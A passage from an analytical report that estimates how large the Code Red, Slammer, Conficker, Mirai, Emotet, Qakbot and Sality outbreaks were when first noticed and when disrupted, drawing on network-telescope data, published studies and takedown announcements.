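where T is the time at which half the vulnerable devices are infected. Early on, I/N is close to zero and growth is exponential. The doubling time, in which the infected population grows by a factor of two, is then ln 2/K, or about 0.69/K. Later, growth slows because more and more of the probes that find a vulnerable device find one the worm has already infected.

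Code Red and Slammer weren't botnets, since no operator was giving orders to the infected machines, but they are good tests of this model. The second version of Code Red chose different random addresses on each machine. It started at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July 2001 and reached more than 359,000 addresses in under 14 hours, at a peak of about 2,000 new ones a minute. Moore and colleagues compared their data with a logistic curve that had N = 360,000, K = 1.6 per hour and T = 16:00. This K gives a doubling time of 26 minutes, and the curve gives the following populations:

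| Time (UTC), 19 July 2001 | Infected machines on the fitted curve |
| --- | --- |
| 10:00 | 24 |
| 12:00 | 600 |
| 13:00 | 2,900 |
| 14:00 | 14,000 |
| 15:00 | 60,000 |
| 16:00 | 180,000 |
| 18:00 | 346,000 |

The telescope was large enough to follow growth like this closely. In a simulation with 360,000 vulnerable machines, Moore and colleagues found that a telescope with 1/256 of all addresses recorded a curve that matched the true one. A telescope with 65,536 addresses recorded a distorted curve. At Code Red's scan rate, it would receive a probe from fewer than 43% of the infected machines in an hour.

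By the fitted curve, Code Red reached 600 machines, the top of the usual background range, around noon and was five times as large an hour later. Moore and colleagues report noticing the influx that morning but don't give the hour. By 16:30 the congestion was bad enough that a filter on a campus router was blocking outside traffic to the telescope. The worm could have been on anywhere from a few dozen machines to 250,000 when the researchers noticed it. Code Red grew so fast that a few hours' uncertainty about the time of discovery makes its size at discovery almost impossible to determine, though the same uncertainty would hardly matter for a botnet that takes months to grow.

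*Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives Code Red's doubling time as 37 minutes. This is probably a slip, because 37 minutes matches 1/K, the time in which the population grows by a factor of about 2.7. The doubling time that fits their colleagues' curve is 26 minutes.

Slammer spread much faster. One small packet could find and infect a vulnerable server, so an infected machine didn't have to wait for replies and could send packets as fast as its connection allowed. CAIDA put the doubling time at about 8.5 seconds in the first minute. Moore, Paxson and colleagues later fitted a curve to the data with an initial growth rate (K) of 6.7 per minute, which implies a doubling time of 6.2 seconds.

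A worm that starts on one machine reaches 75,000 after about 16 doublings and 359,000 after about 18. Code Red doubled every 26 minutes, so its 18 doublings took roughly eight hours. Slammer's 16 would have taken about two minutes if its own traffic hadn't clogged the networks. It reached its full scanning rate, more than 55 million probes a second worldwide, in about three minutes, and had infected over 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Moore and colleagues recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour. Many sites started blocking the worm's packets within an hour, but even the earliest of these filters came long after Slammer had infected nearly every machine it could.

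The fitted curve for Slammer also shows how much background traffic matters. The curve was fitted to data from DShield, a project that collects intrusion logs. It adds a constant background of 28 probes per two-second sample to the worm's own probes, which would eventually have reached 2,050 per sample. On this curve, the worm's probes equalled the background when it had infected 1.4% of the vulnerable machines, or about 1,000 of 75,000, and it had infected half of them 38 seconds later.

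This crossover is about a thousand times higher than the single machine calculated earlier for the same worm. The earlier calculation used the noise level from Code Red, as Zou and colleagues did in their simulations because they had no measurements for Slammer. The DShield logs were evidently much noisier, which raised the crossover.

### An alarm based on growth

Zou and colleagues proposed detecting worms by looking for exponential growth in scanning. Scanning can rise for many reasons, so an alarm that goes off whenever traffic doubles would produce many false reports. In their design, monitors on many networks would report scan counts to a warning centre every minute. If the count stayed above the alarm level for three minutes in a row, the centre would start estimating the growth rate of the scanning traffic with a Kalman filter, a standard method for updating an estimate as noisy measurements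 come in. For a worm, the estimate should settle around a constant positive value, because early growth is exponential. For a burst of ordinary scanning, it should hover around zero or fail to settle.

They tested this on simulated worms. For Code Red, they assumed 360,000 vulnerable machines, ten of them infected at the start, with scan rates varying between machines. In the run they describe in detail, traffic stayed above the alarm level from minute 126 to minute 128, which started the filter. The estimate had settled by the time the worm had infected between 1% (minute 199) and 2% (minute 223) of the vulnerable machines. Across 100 runs, the worm took between 200 and 258 minutes to reach 2%, depending on luck in the first few infections. The filter performed about equally well on fast and slow outbreaks.

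Zou, Gong and colleagues (2005) improved the method in *The Monitoring and Early Detection of Internet Worms* by using the logarithm of the probe count. Exponential growth then becomes a straight line whose slope is the growth rate, and random noise in the counts matters less as the worm infects more machines. This version detected the simulated Code Red at minute 157, when it had infected 0.3% of the vulnerable machines.

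| Simulated worm | Method | Share of vulnerable machines infected at the alarm | Number of machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code Red | 2003 | 1–2% | 3,600–7,200 |
| Code Red, starting from 1,000 machines | 2003 | 1–2% | 3,600–7,200 |
| Slammer | 2003 | about 1% | about 1,000 |
| Code Red | 2005 | 0.3% | about 1,100 |
| Worm that scans addresses in order | 2005 | less than 1.3% | less than 4,700 |

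The outbreak that started from 1,000 machines was already well above the roughly 340 needed to reach the alarm level, so the filter started immediately. The estimate still took about an hour to settle because the method relies on evidence of growth. It would not have counted a stable population of the same size as a worm, however much those machines scanned.

I wouldn't read the last column as a detection threshold of one to seven thousand machines, even for scanning worms, because the warning centre was a proposal and the outbreaks were simulated. The noise levels came from a single network's records, and the simulations tested how the method responds to worms, not how often it raises false alarms in months of real traffic. The percentages also depend on the assumed number of vulnerable machines, which nobody knows in advance.

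Human response adds further delay. If an analyst takes an hour to check the alarm and warn others, Code Red will have grown roughly fivefold. With Slammer, the outbreak will be essentially over after a ten-minute delay.

### Where the theory stops applying

The detection formula assumes that every address is equally likely to be a target. Moore and colleagues list several reasons a real worm may depart from this, including targeting nearby addresses more often and errors in the random number generator. CodeRedII, a worm unrelated to the original Code Red, appeared in August 2001 and chose a fully random address only one time in eight. Flaws in Slammer's generator kept many copies from ever reaching the monitored addresses, which is one reason the 74,856 infected addresses recorded are a minimum.

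The placement of the monitors also matters when a worm doesn't scan at random. The 2003 worm Blaster scanned addresses in order from a starting point. Zou and colleagues simulated a similar worm and compared two monitoring systems that covered the same number of addresses, about a million. The system with 16 large blocks received probes from less than 0.1% of the infected machines during the outbreak. The system with 1,024 small blocks received probes from up to 4%, and its data were good enough for the alarm to detect the worm before it had infected 1.3% of its targets.

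The instruments can also fail when they are most needed. On 19 July 2001, the filter that protected the campus network left the telescope team with sampled traffic records instead of full packet headers. The best record of Slammer's early spread, from the University of Wisconsin, has a gap that begins 2 minutes and 40 seconds into the outbreak.

All of this concerns worms that scan the IPv4 address space. Zou and colleagues considered blind scanning futile in the newer IPv6 format because it has 2¹²⁸ addresses. They also excluded email viruses and worms that spread along existing connections between machines, such as the Morris Worm, because their growth model assumes that any infected machine can contact any other. Magkos, a computer scientist at Ionian University in Greece, notes that classical scanning worms account for a very small percentage of new malware.

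The formula is useful for Conficker and Mirai because both scanned. For a proxy network that grows through apps or preinstalled software, r is zero, so a telescope has no chance of recording its spread.

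## How large were Conficker and Mirai when they were noticed?

Conficker and Mirai both scanned random addresses, so large network telescopes recorded them almost from their first minutes. Their early growth is therefore unusually well documented. Conficker made the news about a day after its first recorded scan, when it had over 100,000 machines scanning. The first public report of Mirai took a month.

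### Conficker's first day

People were looking for something like Conficker before it existed. On 23 October 2008 Microsoft released an emergency patch for a flaw in Windows and warned that a worm could exploit it. Botnet specialists were on the last day of a meeting near Washington, and they agreed to watch closely for attacks on the flaw. *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history of the response to Conficker that The Rendon Group wrote for the U.S. Department of Homeland Security, describes both the patch and the meeting. CAIDA's telescope in San Diego started recording scans for the vulnerable Windows service the same day. On 4 November the SANS Internet Storm Center, which collects reports of attacks, asked in a headline whether a worm was loose.

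For the next four weeks, the telescope usually recorded 1,000 to 2,000 addresses an hour scanning for the service, and never more than 3,222. The number began to climb in the early hours of 21 November (UTC) and stayed high.

Aben looked for the first infected machine by filtering the traffic for two quirks of the worm. Two of the 32 bits in every target address never changed, probably because of a bug in the worm's random number generator, so it could reach only a quarter of the telescope's addresses. It also usually sent two packets to an address that didn't answer, whereas Windows normally sends three. The first scan that passed the filter arrived at 01:44:46 UTC.

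That time is only probable. Aben made the filter strict to avoid false matches, and it removed 80% of the scanning traffic, which must have included many real Conficker scans. But other evidence points to the same hours. A machine that caught the worm through random scanning must have an address the worm could reach. Before the outbreak, about 25% of the scanning addresses met this condition, as expected by chance. Between 01:30 and 05:00 that morning, the share among newly seen addresses rose to over 70%. Aben also prints part of the scan from a machine confirmed to be infected, and its timestamps begin at 01:48:29, less than four minutes after the probable first scan.

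In just over a minute, that machine tried 12 of the telescope's addresses. A machine scanning at that rate would almost certainly be recorded within an hour, so the number of scanning addresses seen each hour is a fair measure of how many such machines were active. It leaves out machines that scanned very little and those whose providers blocked the scans.

The count reached 114,911 addresses between 17:00 and 18:00 UTC. Growing to that size from one machine takes almost 17 doublings, at an average of slightly less than an hour each. Growth had levelled off by then. The highest hourly count before the second version of the worm appeared was 145,586, on 1 December, so Conficker had reached almost 80% of that level within about 16 hours.

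The computer magazine *PC World* reported the outbreak on 22 November, and Microsoft issued an alert the same day. The live population that day, measured in scanning addresses, was probably somewhat over 100,000 during busy hours.

An analyst watching the telescope live could have suspected a worm much sooner. The hourly count had a background of 1,000 to 2,000 addresses, so about 1,200 to 2,200 infected machines would have pushed it past its old record of 3,222. This is close to the size at which the growth alarm of Zou and colleagues detected its simulated worms. But Conficker was at least fifty times larger by that afternoon, so if the analyst had taken half a day to check the data and write a warning, the worm would already have spread almost as far as it could by scanning.

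The Rendon Group quotes a *New Scientist* article that is almost certainly based on the same data as CAIDA's, so it doesn't independently confirm these numbers. The article describes about 3,000 infection attempts an hour for most of 20 November, rising from 6 pm to reach 115,000 an hour by 9 am the next day. The Rendon Group attributes the telescope to SRI International, a research institute in California, and the hours match CAIDA's exactly if they are in California time.

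### How the contact list let defenders count the bots

A network telescope can only count bots that scan. Conficker's operators unintentionally gave defenders a second way to count bots, which worked for every bot that could reach the web.

Conficker used date-based lists of domain names instead of a fixed command server. From 26 November, each bot calculated 250 names a day and tried to contact all of them. Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran (2009), in *An Analysis of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, worked out the calculation by reverse-engineering the worm's code. The bot got the date from a large website such as Google or Baidu and used it as the starting value for a random number generator, which picked the letters of each name and one of five endings, such as .com or .org. Every bot therefore had the same list on the same day.

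Anyone who knows the calculation can also produce the lists for future days. Porras and colleagues at SRI generated the names for several months ahead, registered some of them, and recorded which machines made contact. The bots went through the list every three hours, so the researchers expected to hear from every infected machine that stayed on at least that long. The form of the bots' requests distinguished them from other web traffic. It also distinguished the original worm, variant A, from variant B, which appeared on 29 December with a separate list of names.

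This mattered more for variant B because, besides scanning, it copied itself to USB sticks and guessed weak passwords on office networks. Computers infected in these ways still contacted the names on the list.

Researchers who registered a domain name could count the bots but couldn't send them a program to remove the worm, because the bots ran only files digitally signed with the operators' secret key.

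### Under one million, 4.7 million or nine million?

Porras and colleagues monitored variant A for six days in December and eleven in January, and variant B for seven days in January. Machines infected with variant A contacted them from about 500,000 addresses a day, and from about a million over any three days. The daily figure was stable, but the cumulative total grew by about 100,000 addresses a day. They suspected that much of this growth came from machines changing addresses.

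They took the three-day count as a reasonable upper limit on active infections, which gave under 1 million for variant A. Variant B had two to three times as many addresses a day, and they estimated that it had under 3 million active infections. Their cumulative counts were 4.7 million addresses for A and 6.7 million for B.

*Computerworld* reported a larger number on 16 January 2009, saying that the worm had infected 9 million PCs. The figure probably came from the security company F-Secure, which published a calculation of the outbreak's size the same day. Porras and colleagues thought the press figures were most likely too high, and they had a specific objection to F-Secure's method.

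Each bot's request included a counter of how many other machines it had infected. F-Secure proposed taking the highest counter from each address and adding them up. In principle, this would include victims that never contacted a defender's server. But Conficker left a back door in each infected machine that let other copies of the worm reinfect it, and each reinfection probably raised the attacking machine's counter. The resulting totals are too high to correct by removing a few duplicates. The counters SRI collected add up to about 539 million infections. In Chile, the counters from 208,514 addresses with variant A add up to over 90 million, or about 434 per address.

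Later estimates still disagreed. The Rendon Group cites another F-Secure estimate of 15 million machines at the peak, which others found too high, but says that by 2010 nearly everyone put the number above 5 million. For late 2009, it gives a range of 5 to 13 million computers behind about 6 million addresses. These figures are hard to reconcile with SRI's limits of under 1 million and under 3 million unless the worm kept growing after January or the later counts covered longer periods, both of which are possible.

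None of these numbers is Conficker's size when people noticed it. The best-known figure from the outbreak's first months, 9 million, appeared eight weeks after the first report and is almost 80 times the telescope's first-day count. SRI's estimates are much more careful, but they mainly describe the worm after it had been famous for weeks.

### What the Conficker Working Group achieved

Defenders could also use the contact list to cut off the operators, by taking every name on it first.

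At first a small company, Support Intelligence, did most of this by registering 500 names a day with its own money. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010) describes how a larger coalition took over. Piscitello worked on security at ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names. On 3 February 2009, security researchers, Microsoft and the FBI met ICANN and the companies that run endings such as .com and .org, and these companies agreed to block the names themselves. ICANN waived the fees, which according to the Rendon Group nobody had asked it to do before. The coalition, later called the Conficker Working Group, announced itself on 12 February, twelve weeks after the first report. By then it had registered every name on the lists for the next ten days.

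Conficker's operators responded within days. A version found on 16 February could accept new programs sent directly to the infected machine, without the contact list. Variant C, which followed later that month, also let bots pass programs to one another. From 1 April, it was set to generate 50,000 domain names a day under more than 100 endings, most of which belonged to individual countries. ICANN had to find the right person in each country within weeks, and some refused to block anything without a court order.

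The group also failed to register two names from the older lists, on 10 and 17 March, and some machines moved to variant C as a result. In all, nearly a million machines had upgraded. Blocking could also harm legitimate websites, since a randomly generated name sometimes already belonged to someone. One name on the list for 13 March belonged to Southwest Airlines, which redirected it to one of the group's sinkholes so that millions of bots wouldn't overload its site.

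The first of April passed without incident. A week later, the operators used the peer-to-peer connections between variant C machines to install a spam program and fake antivirus software. As of mid-2010, nobody had seen them use the botnet again.

The Rendon Group reports that members of the Conficker Working Group considered keeping the operators away from the botnet their greatest success, and failing to clean the infected machines their greatest failure. The first judgement needs some caution because it comes from interviews with 15 members. The Rendon Group acknowledges that the operators may have stayed away because of the attention, or may never have planned anything bigger. Piscitello calls the containment temporary and argues that blocking domain names doesn't scale. He cites a Shadowserver estimate of about seven million infected systems in October 2009, eight months after the blocking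 began.

The disruption therefore did little to reduce the number of infected machines, and its timing depended on how long a few dozen organisations took to agree on a plan.

### Mirai's first day

Mirai infected cameras, video recorders and home routers. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017) gives the fullest account of its growth, combining records from Merit's telescope with data from honeypots, domain name lookups and victims of its attacks.

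At 01:42 UTC on 1 August 2016, a single address belonging to DataWagon began scanning. DataWagon was a "bulletproof" hosting company in the United States, meaning one that tolerates customers other companies would turn away. The scan stopped after about two hours, and the Mirai botnet appeared at 04:37. Within one minute, 834 devices were scanning. The worm had infected 11,000 devices within ten minutes and 64,500 within 20 hours.

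Antonakakis and colleagues give Mirai a doubling time of about 75 minutes and compare it with the faster growth of Code Red. This seems to be an average over the whole first day, since growing from one device to 64,500 in 20 hours takes 16 doublings, or one every 75 minutes. The number of devices doubled about every two and a half minutes between the first and tenth minutes, then about every eight hours for the rest of the day.

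The most likely explanation is that the operators used the two-hour scan to list vulnerable devices and then infected them in bulk. Mirai's design made this easy. A bot that found a device tried ten user name and password combinations from a list of 62, and if one worked, it sent the details to a report server. A separate program then logged in and installed the malicious software. The operators could have given that program the list from the scan on the first morning.

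Mirai passed 1,000 devices in a minute or two, whereas Code Red took hours to grow from a few dozen machines to a few thousand. Mirai was small so briefly that nobody could have noticed it at that stage, even with a perfect instrument.

### The packet fingerprint

During the seven-month study, an average of 269,000 addresses sent traffic to Merit's telescope every minute. The researchers had to identify Mirai's bots among these addresses to count them.

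They could do so because of a shortcut in the scanning code. The first packet of an ordinary internet connection contains a sequence number, normally a random 32-bit number. A scanner can store each number it sends to identify genuine replies, but this takes memory, and cheap cameras have little. Mirai's author used the target's address as the sequence number, so a bot could check a reply against the address it came from without storing anything.

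An ordinary packet has a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of having this property. The telescope received 370 billion packets, so about 86 should have matched by chance, but 116.2 billion matched. The researchers found only three addresses that had sent matching packets before Mirai appeared. Two of these had sent five packets between them, and the third belonged to Team Cymru, a security organisation that regularly scans the internet.

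The matching packets came from 55.4 million addresses, over 90 times the number of bots at Mirai's peak, mostly because bots' addresses changed over time. The researchers therefore counted the addresses that were actively scanning at the start of each hour, and dropped an address after 20 minutes of inactivity. This count is probably somewhat below the number of live bots, because it included only addresses that scanned at an estimated five packets a second or more. Most of the recorded bots sent less than 250 bytes a second, or about five small packets, so many others may have been just below the limit.

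The researchers built their methods on Mirai's source code, which its author published on 30 September, so the hour-by-hour history of Mirai's first two months is a reconstruction. Someone studying the packets closely in August could have spotted the pattern, but would first have needed a reason to look.

### A month in the records

The first public report of Mirai that Antonakakis and colleagues cite is dated 31 August 2016, thirty days after the first scan. It came from MalwareMustDie, a group of volunteer malware researchers. By then, several datasets contained traces of the botnet.

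Mirai soon roughly doubled the volume of scanning for Telnet, an old remote login service. Even without the fingerprint, a check of the telescope data for unusual growth in Telnet traffic should have revealed this on 1 August.

On 7 August a user uploaded a copy of Mirai to VirusTotal, a website that checks suspicious files with many antivirus products, and 24 different versions had arrived there by the end of September. The first file was therefore available to researchers more than three weeks before anyone published a description of Mirai. The upload doesn't prove that a defender had recognised Mirai, since criminals also use such services to test their own software.

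Records of domain name lookups go back just as far for one of the later botnets built from Mirai's code. A large American internet provider logged a lookup of one of the botnet's domains on 1 August, twelve weeks before researchers obtained the first copy of its software. Nobody could have recognised the lookup as a warning at the time, and it may have had nothing to do with the botnet, because the operators of Mirai botnets sometimes bought other people's expired domains.

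Mirai may have taken a month to be noticed partly because observers could easily have mistaken it for older malware. The title of the MalwareMustDie report describes it as a case of "how an old ELF malcode is recycled" (ELF is the file format of Linux programs). Like Mirai, an earlier family called BASHLITE guessed factory passwords over Telnet, using 6 user names and 14 passwords, and other malware was scanning for the same devices. There had also been no emergency patch to alert people, and cameras and home routers don't run antivirus software that reports infections to its maker. Restarting a device removed Mirai, so an owner who restarted a slow camera would have unknowingly destroyed the evidence.

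Antonakakis and colleagues give no count for 31 August, the date of the first report, so Mirai's size at that point is uncertain. Their nearest figures are 64,500 devices on the evening of 1 August and 200,000 to 300,000 in September, after rapid growth in the middle of that month. Mirai therefore probably had between about 65,000 and 200,000 devices when it was first reported. It could have had fewer if many devices restarted in August and the worm was slow to infect them again. The 75-minute doubling time can't narrow this estimate, because at that rate Mirai would have infected every device on the internet within a few days.

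### From the first headlines to 600,000 devices

Most people heard of Mirai only when it began attacking well-known targets. It flooded the French hosting company OVH from 18 September and the security news site KrebsOnSecurity on 21 September. The KrebsOnSecurity attack reached 623 gigabits a second, about twice the largest attack any victim had previously disclosed.

At 00:00 UTC on 21 September, the botnet had about 329,000 bots, calculated from the study's figures for Brazil, which had 49,340 bots, or 15.0% of the total. The figures for Colombia and Vietnam give nearly the same result. Nobody had yet published the source code, so the bots probably all belonged to the original operators.

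A smaller botnet could also have carried out a very large attack. Google was protecting KrebsOnSecurity by the time Mirai attacked the site again on 25 September. It recorded 158,839 addresses in one minute, about half the number of bots active four days earlier.

Mirai's peak of 600,000 devices, at the end of November, isn't comparable with the September figure because the devices belonged to several competing operators. Other people had been running their own versions since the source code came out, and the researchers identified 33 groups of command servers with no shared infrastructure. Starting on 26 November, some of these versions exploited a flaw in the remote management of home routers, which caused an outage for Deutsche Telekom customers. The company patched its routers soon afterwards, and by the end of February 2017 Mirai's total had fallen to about 100,000. One Colombian provider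 had 98.5% fewer bots than in September, which suggests that some network operators had taken action themselves.

### The two cases side by side

| | Conficker | Mirai |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First trace | 21 November 2008, 01:44 UTC (probable) | 1 August 2016, 01:42 UTC |
| Size on the first day | 114,911 scanning addresses in an hour, after about 16 hours | 64,500 devices, after 20 hours |
| First report | 22 November 2008 | 31 August 2016 |
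| Delay from first trace | about 1 day | 30 days |
| Live population at first report | over 100,000 scanning addresses in busy hours | not known, probably 65,000 to 200,000 |
| Peak | disputed: SRI's limits for early 2009 were 1 million (A) and 3 million (B), while F-Secure estimated 15 million | 600,000, late November 2016, several operators |

After one day, Conficker was less than twice the size of Mirai, but Mirai took thirty times as long to be reported. A size threshold could still explain this if it was around 100,000 machines and Mirai only crossed it in late August. There is no count for 31 August, so we can't rule that out from these two cases.

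The difference in who was watching is a better explanation, because there is direct evidence for it. Specialists had agreed to look for a worm that exploited the Windows flaw, and CAIDA had been recording the relevant traffic for four weeks. Nobody seems to have been looking for a worm that infected cameras. Merit's telescope recorded Mirai as well as CAIDA's had recorded Conficker, but the data couldn't serve as a warning until somebody had a reason to examine it.

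Conficker and Mirai are weak evidence about whether defenders can notice a scanning botnet of 1,000 or 10,000 devices. Conficker was that small for a few hours and Mirai for less than ten minutes, so few defenders had the chance to notice either one at that size.

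## How large were Emotet, Qakbot and Sality at discovery and at takedown?

Emotet, Qakbot and Sality spread mainly through email and infected files, so no network telescope recorded their growth as CAIDA's and Merit's did for Conficker and Mirai. Researchers first described Emotet more than six years before anyone disrupted it, Qakbot about fifteen years before and Sality about twenty-three. Nobody seems to have published a count of infected machines from the time of those first descriptions. The well-known figures come from the disruptions or the years leading up to them.

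### Why a first report needs no count

An analyst needs only one copy of a malicious file to describe it. When a customer sends a suspicious file to an antivirus company, an analyst there can work out what it does, name it and write a rule that lets the company's products recognise it, without knowing how many machines have the file.

Sality was easy to notice on a single machine. Falliere (2011), in *Sality*, a study he wrote at Symantec, dates its first public occurrence to June 2003. It was then a virus in the strict sense, meaning that it attached itself to other programs. It recorded what the victim typed, collected stored passwords and emailed them to its author through servers in Russia. Kleissner (2015), in *Sality*, a conference presentation, reproduces a description from the security company Sophos, according to which some early copies also displayed a message telling the user to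 say "bye-bye" to their data. The message appeared between the 10th and the 12th of the month, whenever the minute equalled the hour.

A family of malicious software can also change greatly while keeping its name. In 2003, Sality's author had no easy way to send it new instructions. Later versions downloaded other malicious software from fixed web addresses, and in 2008 or slightly earlier the author added a peer-to-peer network. The first reports of Emotet, in 2014, describe a banking trojan, which is software that steals bank logins. By 2019 Emotet was sending spam around the world. The first report of such a family may therefore predate the network that the police eventually disrupted.

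### Emotet: a count of the machines that sent spam

An Emotet email typically carried either an Office document with a macro (a small program inside the document) or a link to a malicious file. Once on a computer, Emotet copied the victim's address book and could insert its messages into the victim's existing email conversations.

The best count from before the disruption comes from Spamhaus' *Estimating Emotet's size and reach* (2019). Spamhaus, an organisation that tracks spam and malicious software, watched Emotet from 9 October to 7 December 2019 and detected 10.9 million emails from 120,764 addresses in 193 countries. On the busiest day, just over 18,000 addresses sent spam.

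Address churn over two months makes the total of 120,764 too high as a count of spamming computers, but it is still too low for the whole botnet because it leaves out infected computers that weren't sending spam. Spamhaus suspected that the botnet was much larger. Churn inflates the daily peak less, but the peak also leaves out the idle computers, and their number can't be determined from spam.

The operators also limited how much email they sent. They reached about 8 million different recipients, usually with no more than one message each per day, and each address in the data sent an average of about 90 detected emails in two months. Spamhaus thought this restraint helped the operators, since being too "noisy" can be dangerous for them. But a botnet that spreads by email has to contact strangers, and some of them collect spam professionally, as Spamhaus does. Spamhaus already knew Emotet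 and could date its return from a break to 16 September 2019.

Police forces from several countries took over Emotet's servers in January 2021. Britain's National Crime Agency had been mapping those servers for nearly two years, according to ITPro's *Europol takes down 'dangerous' Emotet botnet*, so the mapping began about five years after Emotet was first reported. American prosecutors put the number of computers infected between April 2020 and January 2021 at about 1.6 million.

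The prosecutors' number is 13 times the Spamhaus figure, but that doesn't show that Emotet had grown. It covers more than nine months instead of two, and includes computers that never sent spam. Because it is a cumulative total, the number of computers still infected on the day of the operation must have been smaller, unless hardly any had been cleaned during that period.

Eurojust's *World’s most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* reports that during the operation the Dutch police found a database of email addresses, usernames and passwords stolen by Emotet, and let people check whether their own address was in it. The size of this database is a poor measure of the number of bots, because one infected office computer can hold the details of hundreds of people.

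Emotet was active again by late 2021, less than a year after the operation. The January 2021 figure therefore isn't its final size either.

### Qakbot: a database that starts too late

Qakbot dates from the late 2000s and in its later years spread mostly through malicious email. There seems to be no record of how many computers it had infected when researchers first described it. The best data come from the operators' database, which the FBI copied as part of the disruption of 29 August 2023. But the database begins in July 2019, at least a decade after Qakbot appeared.

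The FBI said it had identified more than 700,000 infected computers. Ten days after the disruption, Shadowserver began sharing parts of the database with network owners and described it as a record of over 700,000 separate infections in 230 countries. Both figures almost certainly come from the same records, so they are not independent estimates.

Neither figure is the number of computers infected on the day of the disruption. Shadowserver called the infections historical and shared the list so that network owners could also look for other malware that had arrived through Qakbot, which is worth doing even on a computer that lost Qakbot years earlier. The number of computers still infected that day could have been a small fraction of 700,000, depending on how long infections lasted.

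### Sality: seven years without a size estimate

Sality attached itself to program files on every drive it could reach, including shared drives on office networks. It also put infected copies of Windows Calculator or Minesweeper on USB sticks. None of this involved scanning the internet. CrowdStrike notes that these methods kept regenerating infections without any effort from the operator.

Falliere (2010), in *All-in-One Malware*, described Sality's peer-to-peer network in detail in May 2010 but did not give its size. The earliest recoverable estimate comes from a later Symantec post, at least seven years after the first report of Sality. For that estimate, an analyst ran a crawler for two days and collected about 12,000 addresses.

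Sality's bots shared only the addresses of super peers, machines that others can contact directly from the internet. Computers behind a home router or a company firewall never appeared in these exchanges. To account for them, the analyst multiplied the number of super peers by ten, a guess based on how rare directly reachable computers had become. This gave an estimate of at least about 100,000 computers.

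A better measurement soon showed that the guess was low. By 2011 Falliere was running a sensor that imitated a super peer and could also detect bots behind firewalls. Between 8,000 and 10,000 real super peers were active at any moment. In July 2011 the sensor received traffic from more than a million addresses a day, or over 100 for every active super peer.

Part of that gap arises because one count covers a whole day and the other a single minute, and part because some machines changed addresses during the day. But in the Torpig botnet, the number of addresses seen in a day exceeded the number of bots by only 36.5%, so address changes alone would probably not turn a tenfold gap into a hundredfold one. Falliere cautiously estimated that hundreds of thousands of machines were infected.

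Sality probably already had several hundred thousand machines when it was first measured. Antivirus companies had been detecting it since 2003, so this isn't evidence that it became visible at that size.

### An internet-wide scan that drew no public report

In February 2011 Sality's operators sent their bots a program that searched the internet for telephone servers, probably to break into accounts on them later. CAIDA's network telescope recorded the scan, and *Analysis of a “/0” Stealth Scan from a Botnet* (Dainotti, King and colleagues) later reconstructed it. The scan lasted about 12 days and came from 2,954,108 IP addresses. The largest number of addresses that probed the telescope in one hour was 160,264, and the largest number in five minutes was 21,829.

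The source addresses were very probably real. Egypt was cut off from the internet when the scan began, and the telescope received no probes from Egyptian addresses until the country was reconnected.

The hourly peak is a minimum for the live population, because many of the Sality bots active in any given hour must have missed the telescope completely. On average, each source address reached fewer than seven of the telescope's addresses during the whole scan. By comparison, the infected machine that Aben examined during Conficker's first hours tried 12 in just over a minute.

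The scan was also hard to notice from anywhere else. An ordinary scanner might try 10.0.0.1, then 10.0.0.2, and so on through one organisation's network. Sality's bots counted through the addresses with the four numbers in reverse order, trying 10.0.0.1, then 11.0.0.1, then 12.0.0.1, so consecutive probes went to different parts of the internet. The bots' targets also overlapped little, and an average target received probes from only 1.39 source addresses.

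A block of 256 telescope addresses received an average of 309 probes over the 12 days, or about one an hour. If the rest of the internet received them at the same rate, a company with a block that size would have seen about one odd probe an hour, usually from an address it had not seen before, and would have had little reason to investigate.

Dainotti and colleagues knew of no public report of the scan at the time, from people watching network traffic or from the owners of telephone servers. Symantec found the scanning program by monitoring Sality's peer-to-peer network, not by noticing the probes. The lack of reports weakens the case for a size threshold, because at least 160,000 addresses were active in one hour, more than Conficker had on the day it made the news, and they were scanning what appears to have been the entire internet.

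### Infected machines that the operator couldn't reach

By 2015 the security company LookingGlass was measuring Sality's size by crawling its peer-to-peer network and by running sinkholes at domain names from the lists of download addresses that the operator had sent to the bots over the years. Kleissner, who presented the results, reported up to two million IP addresses a day and estimated four million infections worldwide.

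The peer-to-peer counts were much lower, at 507,692 addresses on 22 July 2014 and 320,652 on 24 September 2015. The percentages in a country breakdown for 23 September 2015 imply a total of about 1.34 million addresses that day, of which 20% came from the peer-to-peer network and 80% from the sinkholes.

Many machines infected with Sality had probably lost contact with its peer-to-peer network but kept trying old download addresses. The operator had used hacked websites and let many domain names lapse, so a defender could register the expired domains and receive connections from these machines. They were still infected, but the operator might no longer have been able to send them new instructions through the network. An estimate of infected machines can therefore be several times higher than an estimate of machines the operator controls, even if both are accurate.

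None of these infections was hard to detect. Kleissner said that practically any antivirus program would find and remove Sality, and that turning on Windows updates was enough because Microsoft's removal tool would then delete it. India, Egypt, Vietnam and Pakistan had the most infected addresses, which he attributed to pirated copies of Windows with updates turned off and to missing antivirus software. Sality had been in antivirus databases for twelve years, but it remained large because nobody was checking those computers.

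### 15,000 machines, one million machines and 11 million addresses

On 31 August 2026, CrowdStrike and its partners cut the operator off from the bots. The announcements over the next two days contained three figures that seem to contradict each other. CrowdStrike reported over 15,000 infected machines. According to The Brussels Times (2026), Europol said the botnet had given its operator access to as many as one million machines at its peak, and that investigators had linked more than 11 million addresses to it. The U.S. Department of Justice did not give a size.

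The 15,000 are machines that the operator could still reach at the end, the million is the peak number of such machines, and the 11 million is a running total of addresses. CircleID's *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades* notes that Europol's two figures refer to historical reach. The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026) paraphrases Europol's statement as describing the botnet's targets as "thousands of infected computers".

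The earlier measurements help to check whether the figures are plausible.

| Date | Figure | Method | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2010 or later | at least 100,000 computers | two-day crawl, multiplied by ten | Symantec |
| February 2011 | 160,264 addresses in the busiest hour | scans recorded by a telescope | Dainotti and colleagues |
| July 2011 | over 1 million addresses a day | contacts with an imitation super peer | Falliere |
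| July 2014 | 507,692 addresses | peer-to-peer count | Kleissner |
| September 2015 | 320,652 addresses | peer-to-peer count | Kleissner |
| 2015 | up to 2 million addresses a day | mostly sinkholes at old domain names | Kleissner |
| August 2026 | over 15,000 machines | no method or time window given | CrowdStrike |

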